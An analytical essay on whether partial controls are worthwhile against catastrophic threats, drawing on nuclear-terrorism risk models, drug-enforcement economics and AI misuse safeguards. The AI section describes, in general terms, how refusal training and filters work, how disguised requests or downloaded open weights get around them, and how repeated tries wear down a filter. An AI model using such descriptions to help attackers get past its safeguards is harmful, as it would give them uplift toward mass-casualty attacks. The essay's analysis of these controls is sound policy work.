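# Is partial interdiction worth it when a single success is catastrophic?

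## The argument against partial interdiction

Interdiction means stopping illicit goods, money or knowledge before they reach someone who would use them to do harm. Customs officers do this when they search a shipping container, banks when they freeze a suspicious transfer, and AI companies when they train a model to decline certain requests. Interdiction is almost always partial, meaning that it stops some attempts to obtain or move something dangerous, but not all of them. For most purposes this is acceptable, and a police force that recovers a third of stolen cars is still doing something useful. The dispute is about cases in which a single failure would be catastrophic, where some people think a control that works most of the time is hardly better than none.

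The best-known version of this argument came from the Provisional IRA, a terrorist group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 it bombed the Brighton hotel where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The bomb killed five people and injured thirty-four, but Thatcher was unhurt. In a statement later that day, quoted in *The Iron Lady and the IRA* (McIntyre, 2024), the group told the government that "we only have to be lucky once", whereas "You will have to be lucky always."

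The line was only half true as a description of the IRA's campaign. The harm from most of its bombs was cumulative, and McIntyre describes a British government that seemed willing to put up with an "acceptable level" of IRA violence. Killing the prime minister would have been a different kind of success, but the IRA never achieved it. Spencer Perceval, shot in 1812, is still the only British prime minister to have been assassinated. The line has lasted longer in writing about nuclear weapons. An essay in the Claremont Review of Books quotes it and calls it unsurprising that senior security figures, and the investor Warren Buffett, consider nuclear terrorism "inevitable".

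### Harm that adds up and harm from one event

The harm cocaine does grows with the amount that reaches users. Potter, in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, cites US Drug Enforcement Administration estimates that traffickers lost 10 to 15 percent of the cocaine they sent from South America towards the United States in 2004, through seizure or mishap on the way. If nobody had replaced those shipments, American users would have had that much less cocaine and, roughly, that much less harm from it. Traffickers do replace them, which makes the actual benefit harder to calculate. But where harm accumulates, a control does some good for every unit it stops, even when other units get through.

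A group that wants to cause a nuclear explosion needs only one working weapon, and once that weapon has gone off, having stopped earlier plots is little comfort. An engineered epidemic is more extreme still, because the pathogen can keep spreading from person to person without further action by the attackers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines home biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions.

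Averages hide this difference. One forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, considers AI models that give amateurs significant help. It estimates that letting anyone download them would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if companies kept them behind strong safeguards. That is one writer's rough estimate, and most of it comes from a small chance of a very large event. A 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people gives the same average as a drug that kills 100,000 people every year. A health ministry could tell fairly soon whether a control on the drug was working, but in most years there would be no attack whether or not a control on attacks worked.

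### The five premises

The argument uses three terms. The first is *attempt*, which means one serious effort by one person or group to carry out a catastrophic attack. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, made an attempt when it tried and failed to attack with anthrax. A teenager who types an alarming question into a chatbot has not made a serious effort, so that doesn't count. For novices, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) counts an effort as an attempt if it involves more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm.

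A *barrier* is any step that an attacker must pass, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. Guards at a uranium store are a barrier, and so is the difficulty of building a bomb once the uranium is in hand. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch* page summarises a talk by Michael Levi, who wrote *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007). He compared bomb designs on the internet to car manuals, because owning the manual does not mean that you can build a car in your garage.

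The *interdiction rate* is the share of attempts that a control stops, counting only those that would otherwise have succeeded. If ten attempts would have succeeded and the control stops seven, the rate is 70 percent. Arresting a smuggler whose "uranium" is scrap metal doesn't raise the rate, because that attempt would have failed anyway.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. One success is catastrophic.
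2. A partial control lets some attempts through.
3. Attackers, or others like them, keep trying until one succeeds.
4. So the control only postpones the catastrophe.
5. Postponement is not worth the cost.

If all five lines hold, a partial control is not worth having. Line (4) is inferred from (2) and (3), and the other four need independent support.

People rarely state all five together, but most have serious defenders. The fullest defence of the third is *How vulnerable is the world?*, an essay by Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe that Mind Matters (2021) quotes at length. They argue that some fraction of people will choose any action, however immoral or self-defeating, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge or a wish to extort. They call these people "the apocalyptic residual" and conclude that any sufficiently easy tool of mass destruction is "virtually certain" to devastate civilisation.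 This supports premise (3) better than the persistence of any one group could, since the attackers need not know one another or even live in the same decade. But the argument depends on the tool being easy to use, and a control that makes the tool harder to get or use makes that condition less likely to hold.

Graham Allison, a former US assistant secretary of defense, accepted something close to the argument's first four lines when he assessed the policies of his day. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison 2008) gave odds of more than 50 percent that terrorists would devastate a great city with a nuclear weapon within a decade if governments did no more and no less than they were doing. No such attack came, but that does little to show the forecast was wrong, because it assumed unchanged policy and was never a certainty. Allison rejected fatalism and argued that affordable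 measures could reduce the chance to "nearly zero". In a retrospective for NDU Press (2018), he conceded that calling such an attack both "inevitable" on the current path and "preventable" looked like a contradiction.

So the same premises can lead people to give up on controls or to insist on nearly perfect ones. Levi thought the debate was badly split between "nuclear zealots", who were almost sure of an attack, and "nuclear atheists", who put the odds near zero. He complained that fixation on the worst case makes people "demand perfect defenses".

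### What would make each premise false

The argument as it stands must be flawed, because it leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone believes. No guard force at a uranium store can stop every conceivable thief, so by the same five steps the guards are a waste of money. A defender could reply that good guards stop nearly everybody, but then the objection is to low interdiction rates, not to partial interdiction in general, which includes everything from 5 percent to 99 percent.

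Premise (1) would be false if the event were smaller than people assume. Issues in Science and Technology's *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* cites the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1946 warning that a few men with a smuggled bomb could blow up New York, but says the blast of a Hiroshima-size device would cover about 1 percent of the city's area. Fire and fallout could spread the destruction further, and the attack would still be catastrophic. But the argument needs "catastrophic" to mean that further successes hardly matter after the first. If ten bombs would have gone off in ten cities over a century and a control stops eight, it spares eight cities. Further successes hardly matter only when the first ends civilisation or comes close. Below that level, each success adds a great deal of harm to the total.

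Premise (2) is almost true by definition, but an interdiction rate is an average over many attempts. If a control stops 90 percent of attempts and only three serious attempts ever take place, it will probably stop all three. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the rate, and nobody knows that number well for nuclear and biological attacks.

Levi's second answer was to reverse the IRA's line. A nuclear plot passes through stages, from getting the material or a weapon to moving it across borders and detonating it. The plotters must succeed at every stage, so the defenders need to stop them at only one. A 2011 column in Townhall reports that the political scientist John Mueller made the same reversal for al-Qaeda. The IRA and Levi are both right, because the IRA was counting attempts and Levi was counting the barriers within one attempt. The defender's position gets worse with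 more attempts and better with more barriers per attempt, so which line fits a given threat depends on how many there are of each.

Premise (3) would be false if attackers stopped. They may run out of money, people or material. The police may catch them after the first failure, perhaps because the control revealed them even though it did not block them (the chance of being revealed is *exposure*). Or they may judge the odds too poor and do something else, which strategists call *deterrence by denial*. Campaigns also end, as the IRA's did before it managed to kill a prime minister. The natural reply is that the apocalyptic residual can always supply another attacker, unconnected to the last group. But each newcomer has to pass the barriers afresh, and a lone fanatic usually has less money and skill than an organisation.

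Line (4) can fail even if attempts never stop. The claim that the control "only postpones" catastrophe assumes that the chance of success in each period never falls below some fixed level above zero. If defences improve fast enough that the yearly chance keeps shrinking, the total chance over all future years can stay well below certainty. In that case, the control has prevented some catastrophes rather than only delaying them.

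Premise (5) compares the value of the time gained with the burden of the control, but the argument includes no estimate of either. The premise is false wherever the value of the time exceeds the burden. Time is most valuable when people can use it, for instance to develop a vaccine, and some controls impose so little burden that even a short delay would justify them.

### The same argument about AI models

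For AI, interdiction means blocking the help an attacker could get from a model. *Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that comes from having an AI system. If a group would succeed 1 percent of the time on its own and 3 percent of the time with a model's assistance, the uplift is 2 percentage points. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls nearly the same idea "efficacy uplift" and charts it as a multiple of the baseline (three in this example). Because researchers can't let people carry out real attacks to measure uplift, they run uplift studies instead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these as comparisons between people who do a task with an AI system and people who do it under some baseline, such as internet access alone.

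Developers have several ways to keep that help from attackers. *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, such as one for help making a pathogen more dangerous. A *blocking filter* is a separate classifier that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones, so it can catch a harmful answer even after a disguised request has got past the refusal training. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case uses two filters, one that checks each request before it reaches the model and another that checks the request and answer together. *Access controls* limit who may use a model or a capability. A company can check users' identities or release a tool only to approved people, as Google DeepMind did when it limited its protein-design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers.

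A filter or an identity check works because the company controls the machines that run the model. An *open-weight model*, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the weights after release, and that users can remove refusal training much more easily than they could bypass it in a closed model.

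Open models give the argument against partial interdiction its most concrete form in AI. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, another forum post, argues that built-in guardrails offer "little to no defense" in open models. One could then argue that guardrails on closed models are pointless too, because an attacker refused by a closed model can download an open one. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Applied to line (4), this estimate implies that safeguards on a closed model delay access to a given capability by some months, assuming that developers of open models release whatever they can build without removing the dangerous knowledge. Whether that delay justifies the safeguards again depends on premise (5).

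### Three older kinds of interdiction

AI safeguards have a record of only a few years, while other controls have decades of successes and failures. None of the older cases involves something that people can copy for free, as they can a model's weights, but each bears on a different part of the argument. Drug enforcement shows how partial interdiction affects prices, quantities and routes when there are very many attempts and sellers can pass their losses on to buyers. Arms and nuclear smuggling is closer to the catastrophic case, because a small quantity can be enough and, as Potter notes, odds that still suit a cocaine trafficker may look bad to someone who has only a little material. Controls on terrorist money help separate what a control blocks from what it reveals, since a transfer that goes through can still leave a record investigators can follow.

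## The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

The same control can remove most of the risk from one threat and hardly any from another, depending on how many attempts are made. Drug smugglers send so many shipments that some always get through. Terrorists have made far fewer attempts to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, put the number of known attempts at three to six in fifteen years.

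Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and n the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with chance 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the others, the chance that all of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and a control halves this to 5 percent, an interdiction rate of 50 percent. The table shows the chance of at least one success and includes a much better control for comparison.

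| Number of attempts | No control (p = 10%) | 50% interdiction rate (p = 5%) | 99% interdiction rate (p = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.4% | 9.5% |

The weaker control halves the risk from one attempt, but it removes only a little over a third of the risk from ten and almost none from a hundred. The argument against partial interdiction therefore holds for a 50 percent control facing a hundred such attempts, but not for a 99 percent control.

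Even a large number of attempts, n, carries little total risk if each attempt's chance of success, p, is small enough. A hundred attempts with a 1 in 100,000 chance each carry a total risk of about 0.1 percent, and halving p halves that risk. The total risk depends mainly on the expected number of successes, n times p. When this number is well below one, a partial control reduces the risk almost in proportion to the share of attempts it stops. The control barely changes the chance of at least one success if the expected number stays well above one even with the control in place.

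The expected number of successes always falls in proportion to the chance that each attempt succeeds. With a hundred attempts, the weaker control cuts the expected number from ten to five, which is a large gain unless the first success does nearly all the harm.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. A control might have a 90 percent chance of stopping all attempts and a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that lets them all through. The average attempt still succeeds 10 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is also 10 percent, compared with 65 percent if the attempts were independent. If the flaw exists, though, all ten succeed. A single piece of software that protects every site is closer to this case than a set of guard forces of varying quality is.

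### Risk over time

Attempts are usually spread over years, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of attempts a year, T the number of years, q the interdiction rate and p the chance that an attempt succeeds without the control. With the control, that chance is p(1 − q), so the average number of successes a year is λp(1 − q).

To get the total risk, cut the T years into k equal slices, each so short that two successes in one slice are out of the question. The chance of a success in any one slice is λp(1 − q)T/k, and the chance of none in all k slices is (1 − λp(1 − q)T/k)^k. As k grows, this approaches exp(−λp(1 − q)T), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The chance of at least one success is therefore

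1 − exp(−λp(1 − q)T)

When λp(1 − q)T is small, the chance of at least one success is nearly equal to it, and risk adds up from year to year. In an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cited in Issues in Science and Technology, a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a nuclear or massive biological attack becomes 1 in 10,000 over ten years and 1 in 5,000 over twenty.

At higher yearly risks, the cumulative risk approaches certainty. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, credits Warren Buffett with a calculation in which a 10 percent yearly chance of an attack becomes 99.5 percent over fifty years. A tenfold cut, to 1 percent a year, leaves a 60.5 percent chance of no attack in that time. Halving the yearly chance to 5 percent would still leave a 92 percent chance of an attack.

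The formula can also be used to find how effective a control has to be. To keep the total risk at 10 percent or less when ten successes would be expected without the control, it must stop about 99 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If one success would be expected, it must stop about 90 percent, and if 0.2 would be expected, slightly less than half.

Mathematically, line (4) of the argument means only that any fixed yearly risk makes at least one success nearly certain if T is long enough. The average wait for the first success is 1/(λp(1 − q)) years, so a control that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed doubles the wait. But if the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a tenth every year, the risks over all future years add up to 10 percent, and the chance that an attack ever succeeds is about 9.5 percent.

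### Repeated tries by one attacker

Within a single attempt, an attacker may be able to try the same barrier many times. If a filter stops 90 percent of tries, the tries are independent, and failure carries no penalty, the chance that at least one of ten tries gets through is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). Under these conditions, an attacker with unlimited tries is certain to get through eventually.

US border officers twice caught Gazi Ibrahim Abu Mezer, who plotted to bomb the subway in Brooklyn, and sent him back to Canada. They also stopped him on his third crossing but let him in. Sending people back without further consequence lets them try again with almost no penalty for having failed.

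Now let failure be dangerous. Let s be the chance that one try gets through and r the chance that a failed try ends in the attacker's removal, for example by arrest. Call the attacker's overall chance W. The attacker either gets through at once, with chance s, or fails without being removed, with chance (1 − s)(1 − r), and is then back at the start with the same chance W as before. So

W = s + (1 − s)(1 − r)W, which gives W = s / (s + r(1 − s))

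With s at 10 percent and r at 50 percent, W is 18 percent, even for an attacker with unlimited patience. The first try accounts for 10 of the 18 points, and all later tries together add 8. If the filter is instead improved from 90 to 99 percent but nobody who fails is caught, the chance that at least one try succeeds is about 10 percent after ten tries and 63 percent after a hundred. Against a patient attacker, catching half of those who fail can therefore be better than making the filter ten times harder to pass.

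This depends on removal actually stopping further attempts. A banned user who opens a new account an hour later can keep trying. Attempts are also never fully independent, since an attacker may learn from each failure (which raises s) or keep repeating a method that could never work.

### Barriers in a row

If five independent barriers each stop only half of attempts, the chance that an attempt passes all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent.

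This is the arithmetic behind Michael Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism*. At the book's launch, summarised by the Wilson Center, Levi argued that a small increase in the chance of failure at each stage can substantially reduce the overall risk. For example, a five-stage plot with an 80 percent chance of success at each stage succeeds 33 percent of the time. If the chance at each stage falls to 70 percent, the plot succeeds 17 percent of the time.

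Weaknesses shared between barriers undo much of this protection. If one attacker in ten has an accomplice who can open all five of the 50 percent barriers, the overall success rate is about 13 percent instead of 3. Adding five more barriers that the accomplice can also open lowers it only to about 10 percent, and further barriers of that kind cannot bring it below 10. Insider help is a realistic worry for nuclear sites. In *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it*, Bunn (2020) told students that the known thefts of weapons-usable material had involved insiders. He also warned that in security, "failures are not independent", because a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, may deliberately plan for the main system and the backup to fail together.

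Differences between attackers have a similar effect, even if the barriers have nothing in common. Suppose half of all attackers pass each barrier 90 percent of the time and the other half only 10 percent of the time. The average pass rate at the first barrier is still 50 percent. But nearly everyone who reaches the fifth barrier belongs to the more capable half, and about 30 percent of all attackers pass all five, roughly ten times the figure for independent barriers.

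Dependence can also help the defender. Bunn notes that an open assault on a nuclear site might set off such an intense search that the thieves would have little chance of turning what they had stolen into a bomb. According to Potter, Levi likewise thought that good security at the source makes later defences more effective. Levi's "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism" is that whatever can go wrong for the terrorists might well go wrong, and defenders should be ready to exploit it. He also thought that many groups dislike failure so much that a moderate chance of it would deter them. If so, a barrier reduces the number of attempts as well as their success rate.

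### Mueller's and Bunn's models of nuclear terrorism

John Mueller took the multiplication furthest, in an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that lists twenty barriers a group would have to pass to build and use a bomb. They include corrupting insiders without being betrayed, assembling a team in secret, and delivering a device that weighs a ton or more. If the group had a 50 percent chance of passing each barrier, which Mueller considered heavily biased in the terrorists' favour, an attempt would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. That falls to less than one in three billion if the chance at each barrier is one in three, which he thought somewhat more realistic.

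Such results are very sensitive to the probability assigned to each barrier. If the chance of passing each barrier is 90 percent instead of 50, the attempt succeeds 12 percent of the time. The results also depend on the number of barriers listed, which is partly a choice about how to divide the same obstacles. Anyone who splits a 50 percent barrier into two should give each half about 71 percent, because giving each half 50 percent would halve the final answer with every split.

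Bunn used fewer and broader steps. His main example has two capable groups, each with a 30 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year, so λ is 0.6. A group can try to get a weapon or material in four ways.

| Way of getting a weapon or material | Chance that the group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
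| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20 percent chance of getting the material. Bunn multiplied this by a 40 percent chance of making a working bomb and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it, which gives 5.6 percent per attempt, 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years. (The exponential formula above gives 28.5 percent.)

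Bunn also estimated the effect of partial controls. Better security at nuclear sites might halve the success rate of thefts, cut that of black-market purchases by 40 percent and discourage a fifth of attempts. The ten-year risk would then fall from 29 to 14 percent. The expected number of successes falls by 56 percent and the risk by 52 percent, so even at the high level of danger Bunn assumes, a partial control reduces the risk almost as much as it reduces expected successes. He also considers a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed. Bunn says that this would reduce the risk to 9.4 percent, but his calculation mistakenly starts from the yearly probability instead of the probability per attempt. The correct figure is about 15 percent.

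Bunn's 5.6 percent chance of success per attempt is almost 60,000 times Mueller's more generous figure. Yet Mueller's twenty barriers would produce Bunn's result if the chance of getting past each one were 87 percent instead of 50. I doubt that anybody could tell from the evidence whether the chance of, say, recruiting a machinist in secret is 50 percent or 87.

In a 2020 lecture, Bunn calculated the ten-year risk using a pessimistic and an optimistic set of inputs. No input differed by more than a factor of three between the two sets, but the differences compounded, giving a risk of 27 percent in the pessimistic case and 0.78 percent in the optimistic one. He thought even the lower figure was far too high when the loss would be a city.

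The historical record does little to settle the matter, because a long period without an attack is consistent with both Bunn's model and Mueller's. With its 2006 inputs, Bunn's model gives a 50 percent chance of twenty years without an attack.

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, think this kind of number is misleading. They point out that Bunn's 20 percent for the black market draws on two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which obtained nuclear material that way. They also object that engineers designed such chains for machine parts with stable failure rates, while terrorists adapt, and that a model should predict what a group will choose to do instead of assuming it. In Bunn's example, the ten-year risk would be 41 percent instead of 29 if every group picked the most promising route, theft with insiders.

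Downes and Hobbs say expert estimates range from one in three billion to more than one in two a year. That overstates the disagreement somewhat, because Mueller's figure is per attempt and Allison's was for a decade, but the gap is still enormous. Downes and Hobbs would keep the models to find out where people disagree, which is close to what Bunn wanted from his. The ranking of policies is also less sensitive to these differences than the totals are. Halving the chance of success at any step that every plot must pass halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, whether one starts from Bunn's number or Mueller's.

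The three authors disagree less about policy than about the numbers. Bunn would concentrate on securing material where it is, because stolen material could be anywhere. Levi also put that first but wanted several more layers of defense behind it. Mueller thought the danger was tiny but still accepted that efforts to reduce it further "may well be justified" until the risk is low enough to ignore.

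### Unequal attackers

Mueller gave every group the same odds of success, as did Bunn in his main example. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological threats with attackers of very different ability, which they call power. They assume that power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common, strong ones are rare, and a few are extremely strong. Each actor has to complete a chain of independent steps. The chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply from near zero for weak actors to near certainty for strong ones.

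They found that if a biological catastrophe did occur, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But with fewer steps in the chain, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 amateurs complete each step 20 percent of the time, and ten well-equipped groups complete each step 90 percent of the time. With two steps, the expected number of successes is 40 for the amateurs and about 8 for the groups. With five steps, it falls to 0.3 for the amateurs and about 6 for the groups.

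People have drawn opposite lessons from this. Montague (2023) says Sandberg and Nelson argued that weak actors together pose most of the danger, but this fits their model only when few steps remain. Montague recommends using intelligence work to look for the large footprint of a serious weapons programme. A forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, does attribute most of the risk to weak actors. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology was hard to use, that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became easy to use, and that AI could make it much easier. The post therefore favours barriers that stop poorly resourced attackers, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and better safeguards on AI models.

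The effect of such a barrier depends on which attackers remain. Suppose there are 95 novices, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and five able groups, each with a 20 percent chance. A control that stops 90 percent of the novices and none of the able groups stops about 86 of the 100 attackers. But its interdiction rate is only 44 percent, because most of the people it stops would have failed anyway, and the chance of at least one success falls only from 87 to 70 percent. If the five able groups did not exist or did not want to attack, the same control would cut that chance from 62 to 9 percent.

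## What drug enforcement shows about raising costs

Foiling a bomb plot prevents an attack, but traffickers can replace a seized shipment of cocaine and charge their customers for the loss. If police consistently seize a third of the cocaine bound for a country, traffickers can ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they mean to sell. Users then get nearly as much as before at a higher price, so the benefit of the seizures depends on how much the price rises.

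### Risks and prices

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out the standard account in a 1986 article, *Risks and Prices*, which Caulkins and Reuter restated and updated in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010). Enforcement works almost like a tax. Dealers lose drugs and cash, and they also risk prison, for which they expect compensation just as miners expect extra pay for dangerous work. A dealer who would want $500,000 to serve a prison term, and who has a 50 percent chance of getting one, needs an extra $250,000 to stay in the business. Competition keeps dealers from charging much more than their costs, but they pass those costs on, and users buy less when the price rises.

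Seizures account for only a small part of what makes illegal drugs expensive. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that in 1990 compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent of the retail price of cocaine, compensation for the risk of violence 33 percent, and seizures of drugs and other assets 8 to 11 percent. The price of the cocaine in Colombia made up about 1 percent of the retail price.

The table uses their later figures for the price of a pure kilogram at each stage on the way to an American user, who pays about $122,000. For each stage, it shows what happens if traffickers lose a third of their drugs just after buying them and pass on only the cost of replacing them.

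| Where traffickers buy | Price per pure kilogram | Replacement cost per kilogram sold | Share of retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm in Colombia | $800 | $400 | 0.3% |
| Export from Colombia | $2,400 | $1,200 | 1% |
| Import, Los Angeles | $19,000 | $9,500 | 8% |
| Wholesale, by the ounce | $27,000 | $13,500 | 11% |

When traffickers can replace what they lose, even a very high interdiction rate can bring only a small benefit. Suppose officers seized 90 percent of exports. Traffickers would have to buy ten kilograms for each one that arrived, and the nine lost kilograms would cost them $21,600, or 18 percent of the retail price. If each 1 percent rise in price cuts consumption by 0.5 percent, a common estimate for cocaine, users would consume roughly 9 percent less. The real price increase would be larger than 18 percent, because smugglers who expected to lose nine loads in ten would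 demand far more money. Against attackers who cannot replace what they lose, the same interdiction rate would cut the expected number of successes by 90 percent.

Most of a drug's price builds up near the end of the supply chain, where each dealer handles very little. In an example from Caulkins and Reuter, a smuggler who moves 500 kilograms a year and wants $5 million for the risk has to add $10,000 to the price of each kilogram. A street dealer who sells half a kilogram a year and wants only $50,000 has to add $100,000 per kilogram.

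The table uses an *additive* model, in which an extra dollar of cost at the border adds about a dollar to the retail price. Some economists prefer a *multiplicative* model, in which the retail price rises by the same percentage as the import price, because many of a dealer's costs, such as theft by employees, grow with the value of the drugs. If the import price of heroin rises from $50,000 to $75,000 a kilogram and the retail price starts at $500,000, the additive model predicts a 5 percent increase for users and the multiplicative model predicts 50 percent. Wholesale and retail cocaine prices moved in proportion in the 1980s and early 1990s, but both were falling, and another factor may have lowered both. Caulkins and Reuter call which model is right an open question.

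### What happened to prices

American drug prices fell despite tougher enforcement. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price was only a quarter as high. Werb, Kerr and colleagues (2013) collected figures from seven government monitoring systems for *Assessing the impact of drug law enforcement on illegal drug supply*, a review in BMJ Open. After adjustment for inflation and purity, US prices of heroin, cocaine and cannabis fell by 81, 80 and 86 percent between 1990 and 2007. In Europe, the price of cocaine fell by 51 percent and that of opiates by 74 percent between 1990 and 2009. Purity in the United States rose for all three drugs, although only the increase for cannabis was statistically significant. The review concluded that expanding enforcement was failing.

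The American cocaine figure seems to overstate the fall in price. The series starts in 1990, during a shortage that had raised the price by about a quarter in a year. The high starting price explains only part of the gap with Caulkins and Reuter, who also report a fall, but describe little change during the 1990s and a drop of about 25 percent from 2000 to 2007.

A falling price doesn't prove that enforcement had no effect, because other costs were changing too. Smugglers gained experience, dealers hired cheaper labour, and violence may have declined, which would have reduced the compensation sellers wanted for facing it. The National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001) notes that a price trend means little without an estimate of what the price would have been under a different policy. It also cautions against relying on seizure totals, because supply falls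 by less than the amount seized if traffickers replace what they lose, and may fall by more if the seizure scares some of them off.

One way round this is to check whether prices respond to monthly changes in enforcement. Yuan and Caulkins (1998), in *The effect of variation in high-level domestic drug enforcement*, tested whether past enforcement helped to predict cocaine and heroin prices, using four measures of enforcement against high-level US dealers. They found no evidence that more enforcement led to higher prices. When they measured enforcement by the number of seizures, more seizures predicted lower prices, perhaps because police seize more when there are more drugs about. Yuan and Caulkins warned that their result did not show that enforcement had no effect, and a test of monthly changes could easily miss a slow one. In 2004, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated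 that the growth in drug imprisonment had raised cocaine prices by 5 to 15 percent. That is a small increase for a policy that, by Caulkins and Reuter's count, kept about 500,000 people locked up on any given day.

### Twenty-one operations and thirty-four smugglers

*Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Operations on Drug Smuggling, 1991-1999* (Layne, Bruen and colleagues, 2001), a report for the White House drug office, examined 21 operations and events, including the arrests of leading traffickers. Only three of fourteen operations along the smuggling routes or at the US border (counting two overlapping ones as one) detectably raised cocaine prices. Another four made traffickers change their routes or methods but had no visible effect on price. But all three operations against production and transport in South America raised prices, as did the arrests and deaths of major traffickers.

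This doesn't fit the additive model well, since the model predicts the smallest effect where the drug is cheapest. After Peru began forcing down or shooting down suspected drug flights in earnest in 1995, the price rose by an estimated $3.53 per pure gram at wholesale and $26 at retail. The most likely explanation is that a sudden shortage affects prices differently from a tax. Until traffickers find new supplies, the price has to rise enough to make users buy less, regardless of what the lost drugs cost. Such increases usually fade within a year or two.

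The results need some caution because the researchers looked at four price series and chose the best-fitting delay for each event, which makes chance findings more likely. They also complained that they had better data on the traffickers than on the government's own ships and planes. They found no detectable change in prices when the United States suspended its radar support in South America for much of 1994, so withdrawing one form of enforcement seems to have made little difference in the short run.

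Layne and colleagues also interviewed 34 imprisoned high-level cocaine smugglers, who had averaged 30 trips each. Among those who answered, 94 percent said they would still smuggle with a 10 percent chance of arrest, and 63 percent with a 50 percent chance. Conviction worried them more, and none of the twelve who answered that question would have continued with a 25 percent chance of being convicted. Nobody would have risked 25 years in prison. That was roughly the group's average term, but before their arrests most had expected about ten years, so the longer terms couldn't have deterred them.

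The imprisoned smugglers were not much afraid of patrols, and many thought that a fast boat or a hidden compartment would protect them. They feared informants most. These are answers to hypothetical questions from a few people who had all been caught. People who gave up smuggling early, or never started, could tell us more about deterrence, but interviews with prisoners miss them.

### RAND against the Institute for Defense Analyses

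Two studies in the 1990s tried to estimate what it would cost to cut American cocaine consumption by 1 percent. RAND's *Controlling Cocaine*, written by Peter Rydell and Susan Everingham in 1994, modelled the market to compare control in source countries, interdiction, domestic enforcement and treatment, and found that treatment would cost the least. Rydell and Everingham cautioned, in a passage reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Cost Effectiveness of Treatment Compared with Supply Control Measures*, that this was advice about where to spend an additional dollar, and that treatment might be the best of four good programmes or the least bad of four poor ones.

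In 1997 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre working for the Defense Department, rated interdiction much more favourably. According to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (1999), IDA fitted a curve to the falling cocaine prices of the 1980s and extended it past 1989. The curve predicted a price of about $35 a gram, but the actual price was about $55, and IDA credited interdiction with the whole difference of roughly 60 percent. IDA assumed that each 1 percent rise in price cut consumption by 0.5 percent, so it estimated that interdiction had cut consumption by 30 percent. The government was spending $1 billion to $2 billion a year on interdiction, so IDA put the cost of each 1 percent cut in consumption at $30 million to $60 million.

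The Council's committee did not accept this. It saw no reason why prices should have kept following the curve, and noted that the rise in 1989 and 1990 also coincided with the Colombian government's destruction of the Medellín cartel. IDA had matched shorter price rises to eight major operations, but even in a classified briefing its staff could not tell the committee how they had chosen those operations. If they had picked them because prices rose afterwards, the match would not be evidence that the operations raised prices. Cocaine flights from Peru, for example, had been falling for more than two years before the shoot-downs began, and the fall had sped up six months before they did. That also weakens the case for the 1995 effect that Layne and colleagues later reported.

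The committee also rejected RAND's findings as a basis for policy. In *Response to the National Research Council's Assessment of RAND's "Controlling Cocaine" Study* (Caulkins, Chiesa and Everingham, 2000), RAND researchers, one of whom had co-written the original, replied that most of the criticisms misunderstood the model or barely changed its results. They accepted two criticisms, that the data on how well treatment worked were too weak to support the modelling and that RAND might have been wrong about how price changes pass down the supply chain. The second is a serious concession for any ranking that includes interdiction. IDA read its price data as support for a multiplicative model, while Caulkins and Reuter group RAND's study with those that assumed an additive one, so part of the dispute was over an assumption that nobody had properly tested.

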